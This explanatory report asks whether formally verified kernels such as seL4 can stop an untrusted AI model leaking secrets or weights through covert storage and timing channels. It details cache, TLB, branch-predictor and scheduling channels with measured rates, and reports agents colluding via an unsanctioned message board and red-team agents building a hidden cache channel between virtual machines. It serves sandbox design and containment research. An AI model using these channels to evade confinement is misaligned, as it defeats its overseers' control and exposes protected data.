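# Can formally verified isolation stop a capable AI model from leaking information through covert channels?

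## Confinement, covert channels and the sandbox in question

Formally verified isolation means keeping programs on one computer apart with software that has been mathematically proved to do so. It matters for artificial intelligence because AI models now run code, often on machines that also hold secrets such as cryptographic keys, users' data, or the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Developers put such a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to give it access only to what they allow. A covert channel gets information past the sandbox without breaking any access rule. A cooperating sender transmits the information through a mechanism not intended for communication, such as the speed at which a shared processor runs.

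A formally verified sandbox can only partly stop a capable model from leaking information through covert channels. A proof can establish that nothing leaks through channels that use stored data, and such a proof exists for seL4, a small operating-system kernel from the University of New South Wales. Timing channels are harder to rule out, and the seL4 proofs do not yet cover them, according to *The seL4 Microkernel* (2025) by Heiser, whose group built the kernel. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) showed on Arm and x86 processors that an operating system can still close many timing channels, but only as far as the hardware allows. Neither approach addresses information that a model puts into its permitted outputs. For a model that does useful work, the realistic aim is therefore mostly to limit how much information gets out.

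### Kernels, proofs, time slices and caches

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, with direct access to the hardware. Everything else runs in user mode and reaches the hardware only as the kernel permits. An attacker who exploits a bug in the kernel can therefore take full control of the machine. Linux has about 20 million lines of kernel code, and Heiser expects it to contain tens of thousands of bugs. A microkernel such as seL4 has about ten thousand lines and provides little besides isolation. File systems, network software and most device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs, each in its own sandbox.

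A kernel of ten thousand lines is small enough to verify formally. The proof starts from a specification, which describes in formal logic everything the kernel may do. People then write a proof that the code never does anything else, and a program called a theorem prover checks each step against the axioms of the logic. Unlike testing, which tries only some inputs, the proof covers all of them. But it covers only what the specification describes, so if the specification leaves out how long operations take, the proof doesn't establish anything about timing.

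Programs can leak information through timing because they share hardware. Programs on the same processor core take turns, and the kernel gives each a time slice, a short period after which a timer interrupts it and the next program runs. (The timer is one of the very few devices that seL4 drives itself.) They also share caches, small fast memories inside the processor that keep copies of recently used data because main memory is slow. Whether a program's data is in the cache affects how fast the program runs but not the result it computes. One program's activity can push another's data out of the cache, which makes the second program run measurably slower. From that slowdown, the second program can learn something about the first without using any file, message or permission.

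### Lampson's problem

The idea of a covert channel goes back to Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). The paper considers a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data. If the service does its job badly, the customer at least has the wrong answers as evidence, but there will generally be no sign if it sends the data to the service's owner. Confinement prevents such leaks by allowing the program to pass information only to permitted recipients, which for Lampson meant its caller. He wanted this to hold for an arbitrary program, even though a confined program might stop working.

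Some of the leaks on his list are crude, such as writing the data to a file in the owner's directory, but three others show why the problem is hard.

The service sends a bill and its owner must receive a copy, so the service can leak data to the owner by hiding it in the figures. A strict bill format limits the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures.

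File locks are a less obvious covert channel. Many systems prevent a program from writing to a file while another program has it open for reading. A service with read-only access to a file can therefore affect whether the service's owner can open that file for writing, which makes the lock a shared yes-or-no variable.

The last case is system load. A service can vary how much it computes and how much it reads and writes, and another program running at the same time can detect the machine speeding up or slowing down. This signal is noisy. Lampson's most important point for this report is that suitable coding will still get the information through reliably, however small the effect on performance, as long as it is not zero, though the rate may be very low.

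Lampson sorted these leaks into three categories. The file lock is a storage channel, because the supervisor (his term, roughly, for the kernel) keeps state that one program changes and another can read. The bill is a legitimate channel that the service misuses. He called only the load a covert channel, because it isn't meant to transfer information at all. Later writers extended "covert" to include storage channels, and that is now the standard usage. Lampson's covert channels are roughly what people now call timing channels. His legitimate channels correspond to a model's permitted outputs.

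Lampson's remedies are still useful. Total isolation, in which the confined program never calls on any other program, would be enough, but he dismissed it as impractical because even time-slicing implicitly involves the supervisor. The customer therefore has to trust the supervisor, and its developers have to find and block every channel. Lampson doubted that anyone would have a rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. For storage channels, the machine-checked seL4 proof removes the need for a list by excluding them across all the state that the kernel touches. For the bill and the system load, Lampson proposed masking, in which the caller decides in advance what goes into the channel and the supervisor enforces that decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic. Masking could use a lot of computing resources, so he suggested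 that a customer who can accept some leakage could bound the channel's capacity instead, which would use fewer.

### Domains, senders and receivers

Operating systems apply rules about information flow to security domains. A security domain is a group of programs that the system treats as one party, so the rules cover only information that crosses the group's boundary. Whether a channel is covert depends on these rules. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) favours a definition in which communication between two parties is covert exactly when the security policy forbids any communication between them.

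According to the guide, it is not meaningful to ask about a program's covert channels if the program may share files or send messages as it pleases, because it can leak information that way instead. Similarly, Ge and colleagues consider it impossible to prevent covert channels from virtual machines in a public cloud, which can communicate with the outside world, so they aim only to protect victims from their neighbours. An AI model with open internet access is in the same position. A proof about the kernel beneath it does not confine the model, though the proof may be worth having for other reasons.

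NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *covert storage channel* as one that lets one party signal to another by writing, directly or indirectly, to a location that the other later reads. The National Computer Security Center describes an indirect case in a Unix-like system with levels of secrecy. A process at a low level could try to delete a directory at a higher level and tell from the error whether the directory was empty. Every access check worked as designed. The leak came from the convention that nobody can remove a directory with files in it, which existing programs might depend on.

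A timing channel carries information in when events happen or how long they take. If a program gives up the processor early in its time slice, the next program waits less, and the length of the wait is the signal. According to the guide, there is no fundamental distinction in theory between timing and storage channels, since a storage channel becomes a timing channel if a clock replaces the shared variables that synchronize sender and receiver. The distinction matters in practice because the completed kernel proofs describe state but not time.

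The other distinction is whether the sender cooperates. A side channel uses the same kind of path as a covert channel, but its sender is an unwitting victim, such as an encryption program whose memory accesses depend on its key. The eavesdropper has to synchronise with the victim and extract a faint signal from noise. In a covert channel, the sender and receiver cooperate, so the sender can make the signal as strong as the hardware permits, agree on timing beforehand and add error correction. Ge and colleagues therefore treat the covert channel as the worst case for bandwidth. It is also a sensible case to design for, because a mechanism that carries nothing when the sender is trying to leak information will also carry nothing when a victim is careless, although the reverse does not follow.

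Security engineers traditionally worried less about covert channels than about side channels, because a covert channel needs an insider to send the data. The Spectre attacks on processors weakened that view by using a covert channel to carry stolen data. That reason for worrying less does not apply to an untrusted AI model, because the program in the sandbox may itself be the insider.

### An untrusted model as the sender

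Treating a model this way doesn't require believing that it has hostile aims. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a design for containing AI agents from Imperial College London and Microsoft, notes that the same result can come from adversarial behaviour by the model, from error, or from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. Training and filters make these less likely but don't guarantee against them. Airlock's threat model therefore assumes that the agent has already broken out of its inner sandbox and controls the whole virtual machine around it, including the operating system.

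Recent incidents make the assumption look moderate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined a July 2026 episode at OpenAI. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. The case shows models cooperating as senders and receivers, though it provides no evidence about cache or timing channels.

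Evidence about hardware channels came in October, when OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described using the company's strongest models to attack its own containment. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reported that agents in separate virtual machines, with no network link or shared file between them, signalled to each other through their shared processor cache. The agents were asked to do this, so the result is evidence of their ability, which is what matters for sandbox design, rather than their inclination.

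In the sandbox considered here, a model runs code in one security domain and holds a secret or can reach one. (Developers often keep the weights on a separate server and run only the model's code in the sandbox, in which case the model would have to get at the weights before it could send them.) The receiver is either in another domain on the same machine, perhaps as a second copy of the model or another customer's program, or outside the machine, where it sees only the permitted outputs and when they arrive. A kernel with a machine-checked proof of isolation separates the model from the receiver. The model can run any program inside its own domain but cannot alter the kernel or handle the hardware.

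This is a stronger sandbox than the ones AI products usually rely on. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares five of those, built on small virtual machines, containers or kernels that run in user mode, by such measures as attack surface, known vulnerabilities and speed of patching. These measures help judge how likely a flaw is, but they cannot prove that there is none. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (2026) moves some way towards proof by checking sandbox code for certain classes of arithmetic error, though it describes this as less complete than seL4's verification. *Airlock* relies on hardware that isolates virtual machines from each other and from the host. Abdollahi and colleagues say that it does not eliminate all timing and covert channels, and that a program colluding with the host could still exploit contention for shared resources.

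### No leak, a bounded leak, an undetected leak

People who call a system free of covert channels may mean any of three things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The strongest claim about isolation is that nothing leaks. Its formal version is noninterference, which means that one domain's actions do not affect what another can observe unless the policy allows it. Only a proof can establish this, and it holds only for the observations included in the proof's model.

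A weaker goal is to keep any leak below a proved bound. The US Defense Department's evaluation criteria of the 1980s accepted that some channels would remain. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which forms part of those criteria, counts more than 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It treats less than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings and recommends the ability to audit any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. These limits reflected a trade-off, since reducing a channel's bandwidth further usually slowed the machine for all its users. NIST's current catalogue of security controls still includes a requirement, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, to identify covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth, although the control is not part of even the "high" baseline.

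The speed of the best known attack is only a lower bound on a covert channel's capacity, since someone may find a faster one, whereas a proved upper bound has to hold for every encoding the sender could choose. How much protection a bound gives also depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in under five minutes, but the weights of a large model are so much bigger that the same limit would come close to protecting them.

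The weakest goal is to reduce the leak until measurement cannot detect it. Ge and colleagues had to work with this goal because, in 2018, they judged that the available formal methods could not prove the complete absence of timing channels in any non-trivial system. They therefore built their defences and measured the remaining leakage. Such measurements are evidence, but only about the channels the experimenters thought to test, on the processors they had, down to the smallest effect their samples could reveal. Lampson's remark about noise applies here because an effect too small for the test to detect can still carry data to a receiver that listens for long enough. A capable model can also look for channels that the experimenters did not test.

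One system can meet different goals for different channels. A kernel might have a proof that it has no storage channels, but only measurements that found no leak through its caches. The only limit on the model's permitted output might be a cap on its length.

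## What the seL4 noninterference proof guarantees and assumes

In their 2013 paper *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved that, under stated assumptions, the seL4 kernel meets the strictest goal for storage channels, which is that nothing leaks through them between domains the policy keeps apart. Their proof applies to the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. Earlier proofs of this kind, such as the one for the commercial kernel INTEGRITY-178B, covered a hand-written model of the kernel, and only an informal argument connected that model to the running code.

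The attackers in the proof are a good match for an untrusted AI model. Murray and colleagues assume that all programs running after start-up are malicious and work together to violate the policy. The attackers know the kernel's source code and the configuration of the whole system, and they may run any instructions and make any kernel call. All they lack is the private data of other domains. The theorem holds for every program they could run, including any that a model could write.

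### Noninterference as a comparison of two runs

Noninterference means that if two runs of the same machine start out differing only in a secret, the receiver sees the same thing in both, however long they last. The receiver therefore learns nothing about the secret.

Let $s$ and $t$ be two possible states of the machine, including its memory, its registers and the kernel's own data. For a domain $d$, write $s \sim_d t$ if the two states look alike to $d$. What $d$ can see includes the memory and registers it reads directly, and also any kernel data that the kernel may reveal when it answers a call from $d$. The policy is a set of arrows, where $a \rightsquigarrow b$ means that information may flow from domain $a$ to domain $b$. If $r$ is the domain now running, the requirement is

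$$s \sim_d t \;\wedge\; s \sim_{\text{sched}} t \;\wedge\; (r \rightsquigarrow d \Rightarrow s \sim_r t) \;\Longrightarrow\; s' \sim_d t'$$

for all states $s'$ and $t'$ that the machine can reach from $s$ and $t$ in one step. In words, two states that look alike to $d$ must still look alike to $d$ after the step, unless the policy allows a flow. The middle condition concerns the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides who runs next. It has to be in the same state in both runs, so that the same domain is running in both. The condition in brackets makes room for permitted flows. If $r$ may send to $d$, then what $d$ sees next may depend on $r$'s data, so the formula promises nothing unless $r$'s data also match.

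Suppose a model and a receiver take turns on one processor core. The receiver is allowed to send tasks to the model, but the model is not allowed to send anything back. Murray and colleagues use the same layout to illustrate their theorem. The model holds a secret bit. It can also read, but not write to, a page of the receiver's memory that contains a number.

| Moment | Secret, run A | Secret, run B | Page, run A | Page, run B | Next to run in both |
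|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | model |
| After the model's turn | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | receiver |
| After the receiver adds one | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 | model |

At the start, the receiver can't tell the runs apart because its page contains 5 in both. The model can then compute anything from its secret, but it has no write access to the page, so the page still contains 5 in both. Next, the receiver adds one. The result depends only on what the receiver could already read, so it gets 6 both times. Every later turn works the same way, so the receiver never learns the bit.

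A different scheduler might give the receiver a turn only when the model has nothing left to do. If the model goes idle in run A and stays busy in run B, the receiver runs next in A and the model runs next in B. The scheduler's state then differs between the runs, so the requirement fails at that single step. *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, gives such a scheduler as an example of bad isolation. The paper requires that no domain can send information to the scheduler, because the scheduler affects every domain and could otherwise relay information between any two of them. seL4's original scheduler did not isolate domains, so the team added one that rotates through them in a fixed order with fixed-length time slices.

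Such a requirement on single steps is called an unwinding condition. The same paper gives a machine-checked proof that this condition is equivalent to a property of whole runs, called nonleakage, so checking each kind of step once is enough to cover runs of any length. Nonleakage protects the contents of a domain but does not hide that the domain ran. This matters little in seL4, where the schedule is fixed and every domain may know it. The model can't signal to a receiver through the number of turns it takes, because the schedule has already set that number.

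A policy can let a model send data to a filter, and the filter send it to the internet, without letting the model send to the internet directly. Noninterference under such a policy is called intransitive. The theorem then guarantees that the model's data can reach the internet only through the filter. It doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch secrets in that data.

### From the specification to the C code

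Murray and colleagues proved the unwinding condition for seL4's abstract specification, which is 4,970 lines of Isabelle/HOL, the language of their theorem prover. They then extended the result to the C code. They estimate that this took about a tenth of the effort of proving the condition for the C code directly.

The noninterference proof builds on two earlier proofs. The first, finished in 2009 after about 25 person-years of work, shows that the C code refines the specification. The second, an integrity proof from 2011, shows that a running program can change only what its capabilities permit. A capability is a token, kept by the kernel, that combines a reference to an object (such as a thread, a page of memory or a message endpoint) with a set of rights over it. Programs cannot forge capabilities, and they can use a kernel object only if they hold a capability for it.

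The new proof first derives the policy from the capabilities. For each domain, it identifies everything the domain can read, either directly or through the kernel's responses. It then draws an arrow from $a$ to $b$ if $a$'s rights let it change anything $b$ can read.

The proof treats everything a domain does between two timer ticks as a single step, because no other domain runs in the meantime and so none can see the intermediate states. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but it also leaves most timing out of the model, which counts time only in ticks.

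The unwinding condition then splits into three cases. In one, the running domain has no arrow to $d$, and the argument relies mainly on the integrity proof, which shows that the step leaves everything $d$ can see unchanged in both runs. States that looked alike to $d$ before the step therefore still look alike afterwards. In another, $d$ is the scheduler, and the proof shows that the scheduler's next state depends only on its previous state.

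The third case, in which the running domain may send to $d$, took most of the effort. It includes calls that $d$ itself makes to the kernel. The proof had to rule out the kernel reading another domain's private data while handling such a call and letting that data affect the answer. For most calls, largely automatic methods showed that the kernel reads only what it may reveal. One-way notifications were harder, because the kernel has to read the state of an endpoint that belongs to the receiving domain, but the sender must not learn from the result whether anyone was waiting there. The team had to go through every possible state of the endpoint and show that the sender sees the same thing in each.

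This case also includes switches between domains, where data left over from the old domain could leak to the new one. On Arm processors, seL4 keeps one page of memory that all threads share and that describes the running thread. The proof shows that after a switch, neither this page nor the processor registers in the machine model contain anything from the old domain.

### Why the specification could not leave visible choices open

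The last step is refinement. If $A$ is the specification and $C$ the code, refinement means that

$$\text{exec}_C(s, \vec{a}) \subseteq \text{exec}_A(s, \vec{a})$$

for every starting state $s$ and every sequence of actions $\vec{a}$, where exec is the set of states that can result. Everything the code can do, the specification allows.

Refinement doesn't automatically preserve secrecy. Suppose a specification allows a call to return either 0 or 1, without specifying which. Code that always returns another domain's secret bit refines this specification, since both answers are allowed, but it leaks the secret in a way that nobody could find by reading the specification.

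The unwinding condition rules this out because it covers every pair of outcomes. If $t$ is the same state as $s$, all the conditions on the left of the formula hold trivially, so any two outcomes that the specification allows from one state must look alike to every domain. The specification can therefore leave a choice open only where no program can observe how the kernel makes it. Murray and colleagues proved that, under this restriction, the property carries over from the specification to any code that refines it.

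seL4's specification did not satisfy the restriction at first. In a number of places, the kernel made a choice that programs could see, based on data in its C code that the specification left out. Each of these appeared in the proof as a possible storage channel. The team had to add the missing detail to the specification and then re-establish the functional correctness and integrity proofs for the new version. The choices that remain open, such as part of the kernel's internal numbering of address spaces, never affect what programs see.

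This strictness also extends the theorem to the raw memory behind the kernel's data structures, which the specification does not mention. If the kernel let that memory affect what a program could see, the effect would have appeared in the specification as a visible choice.

### The cost, and the channels that the proof exposed

The whole effort took about 51 person-months over 21 months. Roughly 2 person-months went to the scheduler, 23 to removing visible choices from the specification, and 26 to the security proof, which is 27,756 lines of Isabelle. That is about three lines of proof for each line of C, on top of the existing proofs.

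Murray and colleagues report that some of the channels they found surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. One arose because the kernel destroys an object when a program deletes the last capability for it. The effect of a deletion in one domain therefore depends on whether another domain still holds a capability for the same object, and that difference could be observable. The remedy is to keep a spare copy of every capability that crosses a domain boundary in a container that no domain can reach, so that no domain ever holds the last copy.

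Another channel came from interrupts, the signals devices use to get the processor's attention, because the kernel does not isolate one domain's interrupts from another's. The team could have rewritten that code but chose to assume that the system turns off every interrupt except the timer's. They had expected some other channels from the beginning. For example, when a sender has to wait for its receiver, information flows both ways, so the policy must treat the link as two-way.

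In most of these cases the team restricted how people may configure the kernel. They changed the C code only to add the new scheduler and make one other minor change. The proof therefore doesn't cover a machine that runs exactly the verified code but, for example, allows its network card to send interrupts.

### What the assumptions would mean for an AI workload

The theorem covers domains that take turns on a single processor core. A model's code could run in such a domain, though more slowly than on a server with many cores. The theorem does not cover two copies of a model running at the same time on different cores.

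**No direct memory access by devices.** Many devices read and write main memory without going through the processor. A device that does this could overwrite the kernel, so the proof assumes that no such device is present or that all of them behave. Fast network cards, disks and AI accelerators all normally work this way. The assumption is therefore reasonable for a domain that only runs code a model has written, but not for one that runs the model itself on an accelerator. Some processors have a unit, called an IOMMU, that limits which memory a device can reach. Murray and colleagues hoped that it would let them relax the assumption, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions of the kernel takes it into account yet. (The Foundation is the membership organisation behind seL4.)

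The proof assumes that every interrupt except the timer's is disabled, so device drivers have to keep checking whether their device has something for them. This wastes processor time or slows responses for an agent that spends much of its time waiting for files or network replies.

**Static links between domains.** The system sets up its domains and the links between them at start-up, and nobody can remove a link afterwards, because removing one would signal to both sides. Inside a domain, programs can still allocate memory, create threads and exchange messages. A domain can even host a whole Linux system, so an agent could have a familiar environment. The theorem fits badly with services that create a new sandbox for each task and delete it minutes later, unless they keep a fixed set of domains and reuse them.

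**Correct configuration.** The proof starts after the first program has handed out all the capabilities and destroyed itself. If that program gave the model one capability too many, the theorem would guarantee the wrong policy or not apply at all. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* also notes that confidentiality holds between the scheduler's domains, not between arbitrary threads. A developer who put the model and the receiver in one domain as two threads would get no confidentiality guarantee between them.

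The proof assumes **correct hardware, compiler, assembly and boot code**. The assembly and boot code are small parts of this assumption. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of Arm assembly and about 1,200 lines of boot code, which people review by hand. There is no longer any need to trust the compiler on processors where a further proof connects the C code to the binary. The hardware assumption is much larger, because the processor must behave as the formal model predicts, and that model leaves out caches almost entirely.

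The kernel's record suggests that a capable model would have the best chance of finding a flaw in the code that the proofs assume is correct. According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, whereas small defects have turned up in every class of assumed code. Release 17.0.0, in 2026, followed an audit of the assumed code, and in *seL4 News* the Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting some of the issues the release fixed.

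### Timing and unread machine state

The theorem also assumes that programs get information only from the registers and memory in the formal model. The model's only clock is a coarse count of timer ticks, which every domain may know. A program that times its own memory accesses uses a finer clock, so it gets information from outside the model.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves timing channels. One comes from the kernel, which handles most system calls without interruption. A domain that makes a call just before the end of its time slice can overrun the slice, so the next domain starts late. Other channels come from shared caches and devices. They list possible countermeasures, including banning system calls near the end of a slice, flushing the caches at each switch, and dividing the caches between domains. They adopt none of these because, they argue, each one trades speed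 against leakage and the right balance depends on how people use the system.

They argued that nobody can fully enforce the absence of timing channels on modern commodity hardware, and that the best one can expect is to reduce their bandwidth to suit the risk. They may have been too pessimistic about software, since Ge and colleagues later closed many timing channels, and Sison (2026) describes work to build protection against them into seL4's existing proofs. Their point about hardware has held up better. The confidentiality proof still assumes that the hardware model captures every relevant channel, and the seL4 Foundation comments on this assumption, "We know this not to be the case."

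Less obviously, the proof can also miss leaks through machine state that the kernel never reads, because the argument from visible choices applies only to data that pass through the kernel. Murray and colleagues give the example of porting seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgetting to clear them when the kernel switches domains. One domain could leave a value there for the next to read, and the proof might still succeed because the formal model contains no such registers. Only the assumption of correct hardware, which here means that the model matches the real processor, rules this out.

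The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a fault, which came to light in July 2026, in how the kernel handled an Arm register called PAR_EL1 when it switched between threads. With the right timing, one thread could overwrite the value another had left there. The fault affected verified configurations too, because the proofs assume that switching between threads works correctly. On 64-bit Arm it had been present since version 9.0.0. It affected only code running at the privilege level of a guest operating system, and the seL4 Foundation rated it a limited integrity problem of medium severity. But a value that survives a switch from one program to another can also carry information, and an untrusted model with its own virtual machine would control code at that privilege level.

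### Which processors have the proof in 2026

The original theorem applied to 32-bit Arm processors, but the confidentiality proof now covers three processor families. The seL4 Foundation's *Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V* announced it for RISC-V, an open processor design. In October 2024, a chart in Sison's *Verification Status of Time Protection and Microkit-based OS Services* showed the security proofs only for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V. The confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm followed in 2026.

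| Processor family | C code matches specification | Confidentiality | Proof down to the binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Armv7) | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes, since 2026 | no |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | no | no |

Each entry holds only for particular configurations. On 32-bit Arm, for example, the seL4 Foundation lists the confidentiality proof for the kernel without virtual machine support. The versions with that support have only the proof that the code matches the specification.

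The 64-bit Arm proof includes virtual machines, which makes it the most useful one for an agent that expects an ordinary operating system. Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification work, had to deal with virtual processors and floating-point units, whose contents sit in physical registers and may stay there after the kernel has switched to another program. This required new proof techniques, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). The 64-bit Arm proof still lacks a link to the binary. *The seL4 verification project*, from Heiser's group Trustworthy Systems, lists that link only for Armv7 and 64-bit RISC-V. The guarantee on 64-bit Arm therefore depends on the compiler translating the code correctly.

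Assurance can vary widely between seL4 configurations, and the weakest row, x86, matters most for many data centres because so many servers use x86 processors. On x86, seL4 has a proof that its code matches its specification but no proof of confidentiality, and the proof it has does not cover running virtual machines. Release 16.0.0 fixed a flaw in unverified x86 configurations that let a malicious virtual machine, working with the program that manages it, run its own code in kernel mode.

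The largest gap in the proofs is multicore execution. In *seL4® Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, Lewis (2024) describes seL4 as the world's most highly assured kernel, but adds in a footnote that this holds only when it runs on a single core. The existing proofs treat each kernel call as if it happened all at once. With several cores, programs can change memory while the kernel is working, and two cores can be inside the kernel at the same time, so the proofs no longer apply as they stand.

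Proofcraft plans to run a separate copy of the kernel on each core, with its own memory. The copies would never touch each other's data, so much of the old proof would stay usable. By October 2024, Lewis listed only the first of seven stages as complete. In that stage, the team verified the code for signalling between cores as though the machine had only one core. The last stage is a proof that the multicore kernel matches its specification, and a confidentiality theorem would have to come after that. An older project to verify a multicore seL4 is on hold while its developers look for funding, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Multicore seL4 Verification*.

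The choice of multicore kernel design was still under discussion in September 2026. At that month's seL4 Summit, Zhu, of the University of New South Wales, argued for separate kernels because a single shared kernel with one lock can add around 50% overhead to critical operations. Riverside Research, a US nonprofit, presented a prototype of a third design, in which one core runs the kernel for all the others.

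## How shared hardware carries a signal, and how fast

The seL4 proof does not cover how long a receiver's own work takes. Suppose the model's actions cause a task to take the receiver 300 clock cycles after one of the model's turns and 600 after another. The receiver may read the same values both times, as the proof requires, but the difference in timing still gives it information from the model.

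Shared hardware can carry a signal because programs compete for parts of limited size or speed. A processor's instruction set, the list of operations it offers to software, fixes the result of each operation but not how long it takes, so designers can add hidden parts that make most programs faster. *Towards Provable Timing-Channel Prevention* (Heiser, Murray and Klein) traces microarchitectural timing channels to competition for these parts. Caches and branch predictors keep traces of earlier activity, so a program can affect the speed of another that runs after it on the same core. The connections between cores and memory keep no such traces, but they can carry only a limited amount of data at once, so a program on one core can slow down a program running on another at the same time.

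### Caches, address translation and branch prediction

The address of a piece of data determines which small section of the cache it goes into, and each section has room for only a few pieces. The model therefore pushes out the receiver's data only from the sections it uses heavily. The receiver times its reads section by section to learn roughly how much of the cache the model used, and where. The model can send a secret this way by using more memory for a 1 than for a 0.

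Processors have several levels of cache. The smallest and fastest, called L1, usually belongs to a single core, so it carries signals mainly between programs that take turns on that core. All the cores often share the largest, called the last-level cache, so it can carry signals between programs that run at the same time on different cores.

Address translation works in much the same way. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor converts into physical ones using tables in memory. Because the tables are slow to consult, each core keeps recent conversions in a translation lookaside buffer, or TLB. The first-level data buffer on the Intel Haswell processor that Ge and colleagues tested holds only 64 conversions. A model that reads from many pages of memory fills the buffer with its own conversions, so the receiver's next reads take longer.

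A branch predictor stores a record of how earlier branches went, not program data. When a program reaches a branch, a point where it can go one of two ways, the processor uses this record to guess the path and starts work on it. A wrong guess slows the program down. Unless something clears the record between turns, the branches the model took affect the processor's guesses for the receiver, and so how fast the receiver runs.

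These leaks are large without defenses. On the Haswell, Ge and colleagues measured 4 bits per use through the L1 data cache, 2.3 bits through the TLB, and 1.5 bits and 1 bit through two parts of the branch predictor.

### The time a switch takes

The kernel can respond by emptying the L1 cache whenever it switches domains, but the time this takes depends on what the last program did. Any data that the program changed must first go back to slower memory. The more the model wrote during its turn, the longer the kernel takes and the later the receiver starts. Ge and colleagues measured this channel at 1.4 bits per use on an Arm processor, but at less than a hundredth of a bit on the Haswell. The remedy is to pad every switch so that it lasts as long as the slowest one.

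Interrupts can also carry a signal. In another test, the sender set a timer to go off during the receiver's next time slice, and the timing of the interruption carried 0.9 bits per slice. The seL4 confidentiality proof excludes this case by assuming that every interrupt except the kernel's own timer is off.

### Bits per use and bits per second

Let $X$ be the sender's input, such as how much memory it uses, and let $Y$ be what the receiver observes, such as a number of clock cycles. The receiver's uncertainty about $X$ before it observes anything is the entropy

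$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x),$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of input $x$. With two equally likely inputs the entropy is 1 bit, and with four it is 2 bits. After the observation, an uncertainty $H(X \mid Y)$ remains. Mutual information is the difference,

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

which is the average number of bits that the receiver learns from one observation.

If the sender sends a yes or a no with equal probability and the receiver always reads it correctly, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the receiver is right only 75% of the time, the mutual information falls to about 0.19 bits. If the receiver is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, it is zero.

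The sender can often do better by using some inputs more than others, or by preferring inputs that take less time. Channel capacity allows for both. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give it in bits per unit of time as

$$C = \max_{P(X)} \frac{I(X;Y)}{E(T)},$$

where $E(T)$ is the average time that one use takes and the maximum is over all the ways the sender could distribute its inputs. The formula applies to channels in which each use is independent of those before it. Capacity is the highest rate at which any code can get information through with as few errors as the sender likes. This is the exact form of Lampson's remark that suitable coding defeats noise. Security writers often call this rate "bandwidth", a habit that Moskowitz and Kang criticise because bandwidth already means something else in communication theory.

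When every use takes the same time, the rate is the bits per use multiplied by the uses per second. The National Computer Security Center's 1993 guide, part of *The Rainbow Books*, gives an example on an IBM personal computer of the period. One program sent bits to another by controlling whether a system table of files was full. On average, each bit took about 3 milliseconds to set, 12 to read, and 6 for the two switches between the programs. The total was about 21 milliseconds per bit, or 47 bits per second. A channel based on creating and removing directories carried only about half a bit per second on the same machine, because one of those operations took three seconds.

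### A leak through a shared kernel

Ge and colleagues used this kind of calculation for a channel that runs through the kernel. They started with two programs whose memory occupied separate parts of the cache, so neither could push out the other's data. But both programs used the same copy of the kernel, whose code and data also take up cache.

The two programs took turns of one millisecond on one core of the Haswell. In each of its turns, the sender chose at random between three different kernel calls and doing nothing. The receiver then timed its own accesses to the part of the cache that the kernel used. Two of the calls led to times of about 500 to 700 cycles, while the other call and idling led to about 200 to 600. The receiver could therefore often tell these two pairs of actions apart, but it had much less to go on within each pair. Of the 2 bits in a choice between four equally likely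 actions, 0.79 bits got through. A round took two milliseconds, one for each program, so the rate was

$$\frac{0.79\ \text{bits}}{0.002\ \text{seconds}} = 395\ \text{bits per second}.$$

The researchers then gave each domain its own copy of the kernel in its own part of the cache, along with their other protections. The estimate fell to 0.6 thousandths of a bit per round, or 0.3 bits per second, and even that may not be a real leak.

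Neither figure is the channel's capacity, because Ge and colleagues were testing whether channels existed, not trying to make them fast, and usually chose simple encodings. The rate also depends on the length of the time slice, which is set by a timer that they say typically triggers a switch every 10 to 100 milliseconds. With 10-millisecond slices, the same 0.79 bits per round would come to about 40 bits per second, although a sender might be able to send more in a longer slice.

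### Why a measurement cannot prove that there is no leak

Random variation in a finite sample produces some chance patterns, so the estimated mutual information is usually a little above zero even when nothing leaks. To measure this effect, Ge and colleagues paired each of the receiver's measurements with a randomly chosen input, which kept the measurements but removed any connection with what the sender had done. Any mutual information that remained was due to chance. They repeated this 100 times and calculated a 95% bound for a channel with no leak.

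An estimate above the bound is evidence of a leak, but an estimate below it means only that the test found no such evidence. For example, in a test of the Haswell's TLB with the protections switched on, the estimate was 16.8 thousandths of a bit and the bound was 23.9. That result is consistent with no leak, but also with a leak of several thousandths of a bit per use.

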